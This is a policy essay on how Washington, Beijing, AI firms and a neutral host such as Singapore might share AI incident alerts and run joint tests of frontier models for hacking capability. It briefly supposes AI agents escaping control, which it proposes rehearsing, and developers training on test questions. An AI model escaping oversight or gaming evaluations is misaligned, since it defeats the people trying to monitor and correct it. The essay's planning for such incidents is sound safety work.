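On 23 September, as Xi arrived in the United States, company leaders spoke to the UN Security Council. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the council, "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone." He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to verify one another's promises, and then a global alert system.

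Washington and Beijing have begun with alerts rather than promises, which may be more practical. A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons but has no verification system, so another promise would add little unless governments could check it. An alert needs far less trust, because the receiving government can compare it with reports from victims in its own country.

Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared incident reporting. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg thinks this undercuts the industry's usual argument that nobody can leave the race. It does show that a firm can pause for a while, but a firm gives up much less when it pauses by choice and sets the length itself than when rivals can hold it to a pause.

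Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagreed with both men about the main danger. He told the council that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, and recalled that his team had needed an open Chinese model to fight off the July attack. Any forum that treats open weights only as a hazard will therefore lose some Western firms as well as Chinese ones.

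Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, made a related objection on behalf of buyers. Its foreign minister agreed that human control was the top priority, but Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads the warning as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that favour a few top models over open-source ones. She adds that the extensive testing Amodei and Altman want would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

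The warning has some merit. The conditions Washington set for G42 were mostly about keeping chips from China, and a country that watched those negotiations might well expect the next "safety" condition to serve the same purpose. But the warning applies less to incident reports or published test results, which don't deny anyone anything. A forum could address most of the concern by keeping safety duties separate from decisions on who may buy chips, and by paying for tests that smaller developers cannot afford.

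### Governments first

The best argument for starting with governments is that they can remove obstacles that no company can. Beijing can allow a cloud firm to describe a software flaw to a foreign laboratory. Washington can exempt safety exchanges with Z.ai from licensing, and its competition authorities can say which joint work they would accept. An order from Beijing would also bind developers that have signed no pledge. The two governments are already talking, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

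However, the talks depend on a relationship that could sour quickly. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders extended the tariff truce by two months from 10 November, which would take it to about the second week of January. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts also see the new chip curbs and changing politics in Washington as tests of the détente. If relations worsen, an AI dialogue inside the trade talks could be one of the first things to end.

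The record so far is a little more encouraging. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still called there for more coordination on AI. Bessent said afterwards that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. The talks have therefore survived one tightening of the chip rules, though this does not prove that they would survive a serious crisis.

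Slow progress is a harder problem to fix. More than six months after the launch, the public knows of only one working session and an incident channel, which has no published definition of an incident. Leading models change several times in that period.

### Firms first

Laboratories know what went wrong with their own models and could start sharing it within weeks. Altman and Amodei have both publicly asked for faster incident reporting. As a small first step, each leading developer could name a security contact whom the others can call day or night. Alibaba, DeepSeek and G42 could do the same, and no company would need to join an organisation or show anyone a model.

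Computer security teams have worked this way for decades through FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. But export rules can disrupt this cooperation. In 2019, FIRST suspended Huawei after the US government put it on the Entity List, because members feared that sharing technical details with Huawei would break those rules. Z.ai could face similar trouble today, and an arrangement without it would lose the firm whose model helped Hugging Face in July.

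Chinese firms also need their government's tolerance for anything sensitive, and leading American firms already use the Frontier Model Forum to look for Chinese copying. If the firms start without governments, they will probably share only harmless information and withhold anything useful. Starting could still be worthwhile because they might learn whom to call in an emergency.

### A neutral host

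Singapore has the best claim to have brought all three groups together, because staff of Chinese, American and Gulf firms contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Agreeing on research priorities requires little of a company, but none of the six forums in the table is known to have had people from all three groups work on the same text.

A neutral host could also reduce firms' fear that rivals will copy their models. For example, a Singaporean institute could give the same 200 hacking tasks, ten times each, to unreleased models from Alibaba and OpenAI. It would query each model on the developer's own servers, which under China's October draft would not count as exporting Alibaba's technology. Each firm would see only its own model's transcripts and learn only whether the other's model stayed below an agreed threshold. Even if each of the 2,000 transcripts from one model contained many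 exchanges, the total would still be small compared with the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic says Chinese firms extracted from Claude.

The method has weaknesses. Each developer would see the test questions on its servers and could train later models on them, so the institute would need new questions for each test. The institute also could not be sure that the model it tested was the one the firm released. Singapore has no power over either company, so a firm that disliked its result could withdraw, and only the firm or its government could act on a bad result.

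The Gulf states have a different claim to host the forum, because their governments have kept working relations with Washington and Beijing, and Saudi Arabia hosted talks between the United States and Russia in 2025. They also have the money and computing power to run large tests. If the United Arab Emirates hosted, its own firms and funds would already be involved, whereas Singapore would have to invite them.

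Gulf states would do better as participants and funders than as referees. Through the fund MGX, the Emirati state owns part of the American laboratories it would be judging, and the fund's chairman oversees the country's intelligence services. G42 may soon be American-owned. A Chinese developer would have good reason to doubt Abu Dhabi's neutrality, and an American one might worry about who could read its test results. Saudi Arabia has less invested in these laboratories, as far as is publicly known, but Humain needs American licences for its chips. Iranian missiles have also hit data centres in the region, so a test centre there would need a backup elsewhere.

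### Which route should come first?

Governments should act first, but only to permit firms to send incident notices. Trump and Xi could agree in Miami on what the first notice of an incident may contain, who receives it, and which firms may send one directly. They could also promise not to use export or secrecy rules to punish a firm for an honest notice. This is much less than a treaty, and it would fit Trump's refusal to accept global regulation because each country would still write its own rules.

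Firms could then staff the channel with people who understand the reports. Cloud hosts, including G42 and Humain, should be involved from the start because an agent's trail may run through their servers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could join the incident arrangement by letter without taking part in the rest of the US-China dialogue. Beijing might object to including Gulf firms that depend on Washington, which might itself be reluctant to widen a channel it has barely begun. If either government objects, Singapore could pass notices between Gulf hosts and the two governments.

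Joint testing can proceed separately in Singapore, since it takes more technical skill than an alert and is less urgent. Keeping it out of the trade talks would protect it from a tariff dispute. But officials would then have less reason to pay attention to the results, so each government should name one agency to receive them and reply.

The case for waiting until the governments have agreed on more is that a weak channel could give false comfort. If a notice went unanswered, or if one country used the channel to spread a cover story, trust could end up lower than before. A joint exercise would be an inexpensive way to test the channel. Before a real AI agent escapes, officials, a few laboratories and a Gulf host could rehearse their response to an invented escape and find out whether anyone answers the phone.
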